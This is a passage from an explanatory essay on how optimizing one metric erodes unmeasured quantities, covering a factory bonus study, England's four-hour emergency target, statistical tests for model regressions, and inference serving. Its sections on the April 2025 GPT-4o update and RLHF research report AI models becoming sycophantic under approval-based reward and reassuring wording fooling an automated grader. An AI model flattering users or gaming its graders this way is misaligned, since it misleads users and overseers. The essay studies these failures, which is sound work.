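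Even then, unlimited loss requires an attribute that can fall without limit. Debt can grow for a long time, but the share of calls solved can't go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state that their own example meets the conditions of Theorem 2, but the loss in it is limited. In the example, a system recommends online content, and there are four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The sum of their squares can't exceed 100, and the value is their sum. Reducing well-being leaves room for the other attributes to rise only while well-being is positive. Once it is below zero, reducing it further makes its square larger and leaves less room for the others. A system that maximized revenue plus engagement would therefore end with both at 7.07 and the other two at zero. The value would be 14.1 out of a possible 20, a serious loss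 for a platform that began near 20.

### Where the assumptions fail

A manager is unlikely to check whether a set is compact, but can ask how closely a real system resembles the model.

The constraint may not bind yet. An office with a lot of slack can raise its metric for years without reaching the frontier, and the theorems can't be used to predict how long that takes. But slack alone doesn't protect the unmeasured quantity. At m = 9 in the two-quantity example, q could be anywhere from 0 to 4.36, and someone who looks only at m has no reason to prefer any of these values over another. The table shows the path on which q falls least.

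More of one attribute may also make another easier to achieve, a possibility that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's constraint rules out. In a call center, a solved problem prevents a repeat call, so better answers shorten the queue over part of the range. Such links delay or prevent the harm. But the harm is worse when two quantities are complements in *value*, meaning that each is worth little without the other, as with the contractor's punctuality and care. If the value in the two-quantity example were m × q instead of m + q, it would rise from 9 to 28.6 while the slack lasted and then fall to zero.

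Optimization is rarely complete. Each further gain in m lowers q by more as m nears its maximum, so stopping slightly short preserves a disproportionate amount of q. At m = 9.8, only 2% below the maximum, q is still about 2. A target that brings no further reward once people reach it therefore does less damage than a prize for the highest score, provided the target isn't too close to the maximum.

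Finally, inspections, professional pride, the law and the fear of losing customers can all stop an unmeasured quantity from falling far. The goodwill that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe is a weaker floor, since it keeps unpaid effort above zero only until a bonus makes another use of the time more attractive.

### Factory workers paid for speed

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018) is the clearest test of the theory with human workers. Earlier studies had mostly found weak trade-offs or none, and the team suspected this was because workers knew their employers could see the quality of their work. So they chose tasks where employers could see almost nothing of the quality.

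According to a 2015 draft by Hong and colleagues, the team ran nine sessions between 2009 and 2012 in five factories in Fujian, China, with 126 workers who packed or assembled clocks, alarms and GPS devices. The factories counted each worker's output but inspected at most 5% of the products, without recording who had made them. The researchers hired inspectors to check everything in secret.

Each session took about three days. After a baseline round, half of the workers, chosen at random, got a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target set 24% above average output. The other half got a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The groups then swapped. The bonus was around 40% of base pay.

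Workers produced 16% more per hour in the bonus round than in the encouragement round. The average defect rate was 0.9% at baseline, 1.2% with encouragement and 1.6% with the bonus. The difference between encouragement and bonus is only borderline significant in these raw averages (p = 0.06). A regression that compares each worker with themselves gives a clearer and much larger result, a 72% increase in the defect rate. But the regression uses the logarithm of the defect rate, which was zero in a quarter of the hours, so the team had to add a tiny constant. This makes the size of the increase less reliable than its direction.

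Assuming one possible defect per product, the raw averages imply that 100 units made under encouragement contain 1.2 defects, and the 116 made in the same time under the bonus contain about 1.9. The difference is 16 units and about two thirds of a defect, or roughly one extra defect for every 24 extra units. Hong and colleagues note that the output of good units still rose. Whether the factory benefited overall depends on what a defect costs, which is presumably more for an alarm than for a wall clock.

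The encouraging letter suggests that faster work need not lower quality. It raised output by about 9% over the baseline, and the within-worker regression showed no accompanying rise in defects, so workers evidently had some slack. The bonus pushed them further and also gave them a reason to take effort away from quality.

Nearly all of the effect came from workers normally paid a flat hourly wage. Compared with encouragement, the bonus raised their output by 29% and roughly doubled their defect rate in the regression. Workers who already earned piece rates produced only about 4% more, with no significant change in defects. Hong and colleagues suggest that the piece-rate workers were already close to their limits. If so, they may have given up some quality long before the experiment, and a before-and-after comparison would miss that loss. But the factories had not assigned the two kinds of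 pay at random, so other differences between the two groups may have contributed.

The closest thing to a comparison is an earlier experiment by Hossain and List, who are connected with the same research. They offered output bonuses in one of the same factories, for tasks where managers could observe quality, and found no loss of quality. Hong and colleagues also cite experiments in Kenya and India in which performance pay for teachers raised the rewarded results without harming the unrewarded ones that the researchers measured. So the fear about teachers that motivated Holmstrom and Milgrom, though reasonable, doesn't come true everywhere.

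### A hospital target that seems to have saved lives

England's four-hour target for emergency departments looks likely to cause hidden harm. From 2004, hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered this to 95% in 2010. Managers could lose their jobs over poor results. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target for the week paid a fine of about $300 for each patient who stayed longer than four hours, more than twice what it earned from an average patient. Many doctors expected the target to lead to rushed decisions and worse care.

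Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (*Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, 2023) found that deaths fell by 14% among patients affected by a four-hour target for emergency departments. Their 2019 draft covers 24.7 million visits to 184 departments between April 2011 and March 2013. Every hospital had the target and no good records existed from before it, so they had no comparison group without the target. They relied on a large spike in the number of patients leaving just before four hours.

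Researchers estimated what would have happened without the deadline by fitting a smooth curve to the number of patients leaving at each time, excluding times between 180 and 400 minutes, where the deadline seemed to matter. They used the gap between the curve and the actual numbers to estimate how many patients had left earlier because of the deadline. Affected patients spent an average of 21 minutes less in the department, and those whose departure moved from after the deadline to before it spent 59 minutes less.

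Patients who take longer tend to be sicker, so moving some of them to before the deadline would raise the death rate among patients who finish before it, even if their care stayed the same. To measure the effect on deaths, Gruber and colleagues therefore calculated the rate that this change in the mix of patients would produce by itself. The actual 30-day death rate was 0.4 percentage points lower than that.

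The target distorted decisions. Doctors ordered about 5% more tests and admitted 12% more of the affected patients, but these patients had no significant increase in procedures or days in the hospital. Doctors apparently made many of the extra admissions just to meet the target. Costs over 30 days rose by about 5%, but the quantity that critics were most worried about improved.

The likely reason is that speed is part of good care for very sick patients. Deaths fell most for the most severe diagnoses, where the target shortened waits most but did not increase admissions more than it did elsewhere. When wards were crowded, the target led to fewer extra admissions but reduced deaths by about as much. In a summary on VoxEU, the researchers caution that these comparisons between groups are not causal, though the comparisons strongly suggest that shorter waits were responsible. The explanation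 also fits another English study, of more than five million patients, which the trade publication HealthExec reports found one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed to between six and eight hours after arrival.

The result still rests on assumptions that are hard to check. One is that staff did not choose which patients to hurry in a way related to their chances of survival. The patients they hurried had slightly worse medical histories than the others, which would make the true benefit larger than the estimate. A more worrying assumption is that the target did not affect the care of patients who had clearly missed the deadline. The King's Fund, a health think tank, points out that the target takes no account of how long patients wait after four hours, although the think tank doesn't believe that staff simply give up on them. If the target did worsen those patients'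 care, their death rates would make the estimate of deaths without a target too high, which would overstate the benefit.

Thirty-day deaths also don't measure harm that builds up slowly. *Innovations to reduce demand and crowding in emergency care* describes a study in which trainee doctors lost practice in skills such as complex suturing because the target led departments to refer those patients elsewhere. *National targets, process transformation and local consequences in an NHS emergency department* cites a systematic review that found no consistent improvement in clinical outcomes from the target. These findings don't necessarily conflict with those of Gruber and colleagues, who estimate the effect of removing the deadline while keeping the staff and computer systems that hospitals had acquired to meet it, not the effect of the whole policy since 2004.

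Stoye, Gruber and Hoe have published their replication files, but no direct replication or formal reply seems to have appeared. The nearest follow-up is a trial in which hospitals stopped using the target. According to NHS England's *Impact of CRS on national AE timeseries* (2023), 14 hospital trusts tested alternative measures from May 2019 to May 2023. The health-policy magazine HSJ found that average waits for admitted patients at these trusts rose by about 2 hours 40 minutes between the summers of 2019 and 2022, compared with just over two hours at trusts that kept the target. This fits the view that the target held waits down. But NHS England did not pick the trusts at random, the pandemic began between the two summers, and HSJ's analysis doesn't cover deaths.

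The Institute for Fiscal Studies, in *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, adds that the target appears to work well, at least when hospitals broadly meet it. The data come from years when performance was close to 95%, but a hospital far from the target might find it much harder to speed up care without cutting something important.

### A checklist for predicting harm

These questions are meant to be asked before there is pressure on the number. A later section, "Choosing how to report and optimize both quantities", covers remedies based on the same models.

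1. **Does the metric compete with the other quantity or help it?** If both draw on the same minutes or money, expect a loss once the slack is gone. If speed is itself part of quality, as for a very sick patient, expect a gain, and look for the cost somewhere else.
2. **How much slack is left?** A cheap nudge can help to find out. If encouragement alone raises the metric and the other quantity holds steady, there is still room. If people have been under pressure for years, some of the loss may already have happened.
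3. **How much of the other quantity do people supply without reward?** This is what a bonus can draw away, so a team with high unrewarded standards has the most to lose.
4. **Would anyone notice a fall?** Expect larger losses where nobody can trace poor work to the person or system that produced it.
5. **Where does the pressure stop?** A moderate target limits the damage. A contest for the highest score keeps pushing into the steepest part of the frontier.
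6. **How far could the other quantity fall, and how bad would that be?** For a small push, multiply the expected rise in the metric by the current exchange rate. For a large one, that estimate will usually be too low, and the distance to the floor gives the worst case.

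## Finding the quantity that pays and measuring its fall

You can use a checklist to predict whether pressure on a metric is likely to do harm, but to find out whether a particular gain has already done harm, you need to find the linked quantity and collect enough data to detect its fall. Suppose a company runs an AI assistant that answers tax questions. The company reports approval, the share of answers users mark with a thumbs-up, and a new version of the assistant has just raised it.

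### A search in four steps

The company should start by listing what approval shares with other things its users value. People who know the system can do this in an afternoon.

| What the two share | A change that might raise approval | What might fall |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Reply faster | Checks against current tax rules |
| Computing power | Spend more of it on friendly conversation | Accuracy on hard questions |
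| Length | Give shorter answers | Warnings and exceptions |
| A threshold | Answer doubtful questions instead of passing them to a person | The share of answers that are correct |
| A training signal | Reward answers that users liked | Candor, meaning telling users when they are wrong |

Each row is a guess until somebody tests it by changing one setting, holding everything else fixed and recording both quantities. If the engineers suspect length, they can put the same questions to the same model with limits of 400, 200 and 100 words. If correctness holds steady down to 200 words and drops at 100, the assistant could shorten its answers without losing correctness until somewhere between those two limits. Testing only the 400- and 100-word limits would show the loss but not where it began.

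Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used this design in *From Preference Data to Personalization* to study why language models agree with users who are wrong. They sent 14 models the same prewritten messages, both alone and preceded by a matching profile of the user. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Long analytical text slightly lowered the rate, so length alone doesn't explain the increase.

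Most releases bundle several changes, so the third step is to remove them from the finished version one at a time. Adding each change to the old version by itself can miss a loss that appears only in combination. Suppose three changes each make the assistant a little more agreeable, and correctness suffers only when all three are present. Each change passes on its own and the release still fails, but removing any one of them fixes it. Removing one change at a time can also miss a cause. If either of two changes is enough to cause the loss, removing one leaves the other in place, so the engineers have to try removing pairs. Three changes have eight possible combinations, and ten have 1,024. Changes released close together are also hard to separate afterward, as in the Claude Code incident described in "Checking a gain in speed or cost when serving a model".

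These steps cover only the quantities that someone thought to list. The last step is to have experts read a random sample of answers from both versions, without knowing which is which, and describe in their own words anything that seems wrong. If a new fault affects 1% of answers, an expert who reads 100 answers has a 63% chance of seeing it, and one who reads 300 has a 95% chance. The company should also read complaints. They are a poor guide to how common a problem is, because most people never write in, but engineers can use them to decide what to measure next.

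### Why comparing different systems is not enough

Comparing the scores of many existing assistants to see whether the popular ones are less often correct is easier than running the experiments, but it can hide a real trade-off or make one appear where none exists.

Biologists use the *Y-model* to describe the first problem. Each animal divides its food between traits, such as defenses against predators and defenses against parasites, so more of one means less of the other. *A shared mechanism of defense against predators and parasites* (Beckerman, de Roij and colleagues, 2013) explains that the two traits can still be positively correlated across animals if food intake varies a lot and the division varies little.

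The same can happen with companies. Say three companies have training budgets of 10, 20 and 30 units, and each unit buys one point of approval or one point of correctness. The first company spends 4 units on approval and 6 on correctness, the second 11 and 9, and the third 14 and 16. Approval and correctness have a correlation of 0.9 across the three companies, but none can gain a point of approval within its budget without giving up a point of correctness.

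Language models differ enormously in how much has gone into them. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, compared 96 configurations of recent models on twelve benchmarks and found a positive correlation between every pair of benchmarks, with an average of 0.79. Part of the reason is age. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that early models are bad at everything and late ones good at everything, which inflates correlations when researchers pool them. Among models from 2023 and early 2024, the average correlation between four benchmarks was 0.90. Among those released from September 2024 it was 0.43, though that group has only four models. Comparing models of similar age helps, but they still differ in far more than one setting. (Refusal data across models have the same weakness, which matters in "Checking a refusal rate".)

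The opposite error comes from looking only at systems that did well overall. Suppose nine assistants each score 1, 2 or 3 on approval and on correctness, with one assistant for each combination, so the two scores are unrelated. A magazine adds each assistant's two scores and recommends those with a total of at least 4.

| | Correctness 1 | Correctness 2 | Correctness 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approval 3** | 4, recommended | 5, recommended | 6, recommended |
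| **Approval 2** | 3 | 4, recommended | 5, recommended |
| **Approval 1** | 2 | 3 | 4, recommended |

Among all nine assistants, average correctness is 2 at every level of approval. Among the six recommended ones, it is 3 for those with the lowest approval, 2.5 for the middle group and 2 for those with the highest approval, and the correlation is −0.5. Because the magazine leaves out the assistants that are bad at both, a reader would conclude that each point of approval lowers correctness by half a point, although the two are unrelated.

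*A ‘compensatory selection’ effect with standardized tests* describes the same pattern in university admissions. A student who got in with an unusually low test score probably had exceptionally good references, so scores and references are negatively correlated among admitted students. Anyone who studies only a leaderboard's top ten, or only the products that survived in the market, has the same problem.

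### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the old version of the tax assistant answered 90% of questions correctly and the new one answers 87%. The company needs to test enough cases to distinguish this fall from chance. By convention, a test should raise a false alarm no more than 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and its *power*, the chance of detecting a real fall of the stated size, should be 80%.

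If each version answers its own random set of questions, the number needed per version is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which comes from the 5% and 80% conventions. The bracket measures how much the results vary by chance. For success rates of 90% and 87%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.2031 / 0.0009, or about 1,770 questions per version.

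The company can do much better by giving both versions the same questions. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, build on a 1947 test by the statistician Quinn McNemar, who saw that only the cases on which two versions disagree can show which is better. If d is the share of questions on which they disagree, then

n = 7.85 × [d − (p₁ − p₂)²] / (p₁ − p₂)²

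Suppose the two versions disagree on 5% of questions, with only the new one wrong on 4% and only the old one wrong on 1%. Of the roughly 430 questions the formula gives, about 21 produce a disagreement, and typically about 17 of those count against the new version. The chance of getting at least 17 heads in 21 tosses of a fair coin is less than 1 in 250.

| Fall in correctness | Separate questions, per version | Same questions, 10% disagreement | Same questions, 5% disagreement |
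|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 87% | 1,770 | 860 | 430 |
| 90% to 88% | 3,840 | 1,950 | 970 |
| 90% to 89% | 14,750 | 7,840 | 3,920 |

Detecting a fall one third the size takes about nine times as many cases. This is a serious problem for anyone who often releases small updates, because several updates in a row can each lose one point and still pass the test.

Testing two models on the same questions loses its advantage if the analysis treats the questions as separate sets. Kübler and colleagues compressed parts of a small open model's computation, which lowered its accuracy by 0.79% over several benchmarks. Treating the two scores as independent hid this fall, but comparing answers question by question showed it clearly. Chance alone would produce a result at least as bad with a probability of about 2 in 100,000.

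Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, warns that people planning such tests may use a standard calculator built for separate samples, then apply a textbook discount for shared questions to the result. With three of the five tools and formulas Kotawala checked, this gives about half the number of questions needed. In one example, it gives 515 instead of 1,028.

The formulas also assume that the cases are independent, which isn't true of, say, ten questions about the same tax form. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of about 12,000 questions in 14 subjects, Kotawala found that four of the nine gaps between neighboring models in the top ten were too small to meet the usual standard of 5% significance and 80% power. Allowing for similarity between questions in the same subject raised the count to six.

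### What "no regression found" can leave out

Suppose the company tests each version on a different set of 200 questions and finds no significant fall in correctness. If correctness has actually dropped from 90% to 87%, a test of this size misses the drop about 85% of the time. If both versions answer the same 200 questions, and one is right and the other wrong on 5% of them, the test still misses the drop about half the time. Even if both versions scored exactly 90% on separate sets of questions, the data would be compatible with a true fall of almost six points.

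Tests this small are common enough to matter. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) examines systems that answer questions about long videos. In its 200-question comparisons, the smallest effect that a test would detect 80% of the time was 8 to 10 points, but the gains reported in that literature are 1 to 5 points. With 900 questions, the smallest detectable effect was still more than 4 points.

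To claim that an update did no harm, a company should first decide how large a fall it would accept, then use a *non-inferiority test* to check whether the data rule out a larger one. With a 3-point margin and no real change, this takes about 440 questions if both versions answer the same ones and their results differ on 5% of them, or 1,570 per version if each answers a separate set. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) recommends also running an ordinary test for deterioration, to guard against margins that are too generous. With enough data, a 1-point fall would pass the non-inferiority test at a 3-point margin, but the deterioration test would still detect it.

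Unreliable graders make a fall harder to detect. Companies often have one language model grade another's answers, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) analyzes how this affects comparisons. Suppose the grader accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones. If the tax assistant's true score falls from 90% to 87%, the measured score falls from 83% to 80.9%. The measured difference is the true one multiplied by 0.9 + 0.8 − 1, or 0.7. Detecting this smaller difference takes about 5,260 separate questions per version instead of 1,770. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula that uses a grader's known error rates to recover the true score, which in this example converts 83% back to 90%. The correction removes the bias but doesn't recover the lost precision.

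The measured change can even reverse direction if the grader's error rates differ between the two versions. Suppose the new version words its mistakes so reassuringly that the grader rejects only half of them. Its measured score becomes 84.8%, so a three-point fall looks like a gain of nearly two points. Fiedler found a similar reversal in real data on biology questions, where a grader was much less reliable for one model than for the other. Correcting both scores with a single set of error rates gave a confident estimate of the difference, but with the wrong sign. A company should therefore have experts check a sample of answers from each version separately.

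Some losses also appear too late for a short trial to detect. A user clicks thumbs-up within seconds but may learn of a mistake on a tax return a year later, after the company has replaced the assistant several times. Data from a two-week trial would include the click but not the mistake. Keeping a small random group of users on the old version for longer would help, but only with losses that someone records.

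### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The update made the model much more *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users or agreed with them when it shouldn't have. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model writes responses, several *reward signals* score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.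 It also thought the user feedback probably increased sycophancy by favoring agreeable responses.

Before launch, offline evaluations, which don't involve live users, were generally favorable. So were the *A/B tests*, in which a small share of users received the new version. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that employees called the winning version HH. Users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

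The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI's guidelines for model behavior discouraged sycophancy, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022, but OpenAI's release process didn't include one. Managers went with the good numbers despite the unease of some expert testers.

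The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) finds the decision understandable because researchers and engineers are used to trusting measurements over gut feeling, and it is easy to mistake a long list of good scores for a complete one. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) considers the decision the biggest mistake of the episode.

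The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives with each conversation, which reduced the problem. On Monday, OpenAI began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

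But the late-March version it went back to was sycophantic too. Chief executive Sam Altman said publicly that the last couple of updates had been sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept the March version because it didn't want to lose gains in math, science and coding. Because that version was already sycophantic, comparing HH only with its predecessor would have understated the total loss, just as a before-and-after comparison may have done for the piece-rate workers in the Chinese factories. An early sign of trouble came that March, when people wrote to Altman about incredible conversations with a chatbot that they said understood them as no person ever had.

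In its first statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The fuller account added these commitments:

- put sycophancy tests into the release process
- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good
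- give hands-on testing more weight, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before launch
- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

The list doesn't mention testing a combined update with each change removed, though that would have addressed the cause OpenAI suspected.

Better tests before launch would still have missed some kinds of harm. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. An update that lasted a few days can't be blamed for these cases, but they are the kind of outcome a short trial misses. After releasing a later model, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 34,000 users per version and a search of their conversations for those signs, which OpenAI wasn't yet doing in the spring of 2025.

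### Were approval and candor bound to conflict?

If raising approval necessarily lowers candor, a sycophancy test only helps OpenAI choose a better balance between the two. If the company merely weighted its reward signals badly, it could have had more of both. The evidence suggests that approval and candor do conflict in a minority of cases, and that bad weighting made the conflict much worse.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model agree more with false beliefs. In the simplest version of its analysis, every answer that agrees with the user earns one fixed reward and every correction earns another. Training then multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(βg), where β is the optimization pressure and g is the extra reward for agreeing. If a model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time before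 training, it agrees 40% of the time afterward when βg is 1, and 65% when βg is 2. If corrections earn more, so that βg is −1, agreement falls to 8%.

Shapira and colleagues then used publicly available reward models to score answers that agreed with the user and answers that corrected the user. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts in which a user expressed a false belief. When the researchers had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others, which were the majority.

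They also derive a penalty for agreeing with false claims that stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. In the simple version, the penalty equals g. Applying it requires a reliable way to detect such agreement. They have not tested how much of the other benefit of training remains, so it is unknown how much of that benefit is lost in exchange for preventing the increase in sycophancy.

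The extra reward a model gets for agreeing with users depends partly on who rates its responses. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three sets of human ratings and found only a modest overall preference for agreeable responses, often largest where agreement was appropriate. For mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the results differed between sets. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on responses, the more agreeable response won 23 percentage points more often than it lost. In a dataset with raters from five countries, designed to capture diverse values, it lost slightly more often than it won. Thumbs-up data come from users judging answers to their own prompts, an arrangement that the AI researcher John Schulman, quoted by Lambert, suspects leads to sycophancy.

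But approval isn't the only source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. Before training on human preferences, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward, and that stage raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can become sycophantic from training on neutral data, depending on which other models wrote the data. Dropping the thumbs-up signal would therefore not have made GPT-4o fully candid. But neither study tested ChatGPT's feedback signal, so they don't contradict OpenAI's explanation of why sycophancy suddenly got worse.

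The most direct test would be to train several versions of GPT-4o that differ only in the weight of the thumbs-up signal, and record approval and candor for each. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published such a test. Its next default model, GPT-5, validated users less and pushed back more against delusions, and some users found it colder. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The two models differ in too many ways to show how much the extra candor lowered approval, but the company evidently believed that approval had fallen.

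## Checking a gain in speed or cost when serving a model

A company can make a language model cheaper to serve by making each user wait longer or by letting the answers get worse. Vendors commonly publish the number of tokens a system produces per second, and neither loss lowers that figure. Anyone checking it therefore needs to look at delay and answer quality separately.

### Why bigger batches mean slower answers

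A model handles a request in two phases. In *prefill*, the processor works through the whole prompt at once and produces the first token. In *decode*, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, because each depends on the ones before it. At each decode step, the processor fetches the model's *weights* (the billions of numbers set during training) from memory. When the model is serving a single user, fetching the weights takes much longer than the arithmetic.

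Serving software therefore groups requests from many users into a *batch*. At each step, the processor fetches the weights once and produces one token for every request in the batch. With *continuous batching*, new requests replace finished ones between steps instead of waiting for the whole batch to finish.

Users experience two kinds of delay. *Time to first token* runs from sending the request to seeing the answer begin. *Time between tokens* is the average gap after that. In Liang, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-to-Grid*, a simple equation links this gap to throughput during decode:

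tokens per second = batch size / time between tokens

Doubling the batch less than doubles throughput because the gap also grows. Each request has its own *cache*, a store of intermediate results for its earlier tokens, and the processor must read every cache at every step. For illustration, suppose fetching the weights takes 50 milliseconds (ms) and each request adds 2 ms.

| Requests in the batch | Time between tokens | Tokens per second, all users | Tokens per second, each user |
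|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 ms | 19 | 19 |
| 8 | 66 ms | 121 | 15 |
| 16 | 82 ms | 195 | 12 |
| 64 | 178 ms | 360 | 5.6 |
| 128 | 306 ms | 418 | 3.3 |

Doubling the batch size from 8 requests to 16 raises throughput by 61% and the gap by 24%, but doubling it from 64 to 128 raises throughput by only 16% and the gap by 72%. Throughput can't exceed 500 tokens per second at any batch size, because each token takes at least 2 ms.

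Recasens, Agullo and colleagues (2026), in *SLIM*, measured this plateau on real processors. Throughput at first grew almost in proportion to batch size and then leveled off, while delay kept climbing. They traced the plateau to reading caches, which used up the memory's capacity to deliver data while much of the processor's arithmetic capacity sat idle. Unlike the claims clerk in the queueing example, who worked at a fixed rate, a processor that batches its work produces more per second as it gets busier, so the first increases in load add little delay.

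### Record throughput with no acceptable answers

In *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026), Bhimani, Escobar and colleagues measured how far throughput and goodput can diverge. In October and November 2026 they ran 17 versions of openly available models on one or two small NVIDIA computers. A test program kept between 1 and 64 requests in progress, sending a new one whenever one finished. Prompts averaged 2,670 tokens and answers averaged 256. A request counted toward goodput if its first token arrived within 3 seconds and later tokens averaged no more than 100 ms apart.

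The study tested 47 combinations of model and hardware arrangement. On 43 of them, throughput was highest at 64 requests, the heaviest load tested. Goodput at that load was zero on all 47. Nine combinations did not meet the delay limits at any load. On the other 38, goodput peaked at a lighter load and then fell to zero.

One of the models was Llama 3.1 8B, with half of its layers on each of two computers. Going from 1 request at once to 64 raised throughput from 13 to 204 tokens per second, but it also raised the typical gap between tokens from 73 to 311 ms. Each user's output slowed from about 14 tokens per second to about 3, which is slower than most people read. Answers averaged 256 tokens, so the computers finished about 0.8 requests per second, none of them within the limits. At a lighter load, they had finished 0.32 requests per second within the limits.

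Goodput falls to zero partly because of where the limit is set. It fully counts a request with an average gap of 99 ms but excludes one with 101 ms. At the first load where goodput reached zero, the typical gap was only 107 to 173 ms, which some users would tolerate. The limit may not matter to a company that summarizes documents overnight. Goodput can also be unstable near the limit. Across repeated runs of the same test, its standard deviation reached 87% of its average, compared with 10% for throughput. A buyer should ask for the delays at several loads and calculate goodput using limits that suit their own users.

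The load can even determine which setup has higher throughput. Two computers can split every layer of one model between them, or each can run its own copy. Splitting gave higher throughput for 10 of 13 models at 8 requests, but separate copies did for 11 of 13 at 64. Bhimani and colleagues calculated the figures for separate copies from single-computer tests, assuming that requests would be divided perfectly evenly. A vendor who publishes results for only one load can choose the load that favors its product.

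### Which speed-ups can change the answers

Some speed-ups only rearrange the work, while others change the calculation or give the model less to work with.

| Change | What it saves | What it can do to answers | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better scheduling | Idle time | Nothing, apart from rounding | Delay for short and long requests at several loads |
| Exact speculative decoding | Steps by the large model | Nothing, apart from rounding | Delay at full load, plus a short quality test |
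| Lower numerical precision | Memory and time per token | Change any answer, especially a close call | The same questions on both versions, including hard and long tasks |
| Shorter reasoning | Tokens per answer | Cause mistakes on hard problems | Scores at each setting, and total time including corrections |
| Length limits | Tokens per answer | Cut off or squeeze the answers that need room | Share of answers cut off, and tokens per correct answer |
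| Dropped context | Memory and repeated processing | Lose earlier decisions and facts | Long sessions, and sessions resumed after a break |

Scheduling includes batching and deciding which processor does which job. A long prompt in prefill can delay the next token for all the requests in decode, so some companies run the two phases on separate processors. In *Power Aware Dynamic Reallocation for Inference*, Jiang, Chowdhary and colleagues (2026) also shifted electrical power between the two groups of processors. At peak load, up to twice as many requests met their delay limits as under a fixed assignment. They judged their system by goodput because throughput doesn't reflect the slowest requests.

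*Speculative decoding* uses a small, fast draft model to guess several tokens ahead. The large model then checks all the guesses in one step, which takes only slightly longer than producing one token. Suppose the next word is either "Paris" or "Lyon". The large model gives them probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the draft model gives 90% and 10%.

The software always accepts a guess if the large model gives it at least as high a probability as the draft model did. Otherwise, it accepts the guess with a probability equal to the large model's probability divided by the draft model's. It therefore accepts every "Lyon" and, on average, seven out of nine guesses of "Paris", and replaces the rejected ones with "Lyon". "Paris" ends up in the text 90% × 7/9 = 70% of the time, as it would if the large model had worked alone.

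In this example, the software accepts 80% of the guesses. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) explains that the chance of acceptance is generally one minus the *total variation*, a measure of distance between the two sets of probabilities, which is 0.2 here. A bad draft model wastes time but leaves the output distribution unchanged. Some variants accept near misses to save more time, so they need the same quality checks as any other change that can alter answers.

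Even an exact method can produce different text, because a different batch or program may add numbers in a different order, which changes how the results are rounded. This small difference can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely. In Felicio's tests of 19 models, the two leading tokens were exactly tied at ordinary 16-bit precision in a median of 1.16% of steps, or about three times in a 256-token answer. Once one token differs, the rest of the answer may differ too. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) changed only the software routine for one part of the calculation and got different text for 39–55% of prompts.

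Different text is not necessarily worse, but the choice of serving program can also change a model's accuracy. Verma also cites a 2026 study by Pape and colleagues that ran identical weights on five serving programs. One reasoning model's scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, differed by up to 16.6 percentage points. Some of the causes were default settings that engineers could correct. A short quality test is therefore worth running even when a speed-up shouldn't affect the answers.

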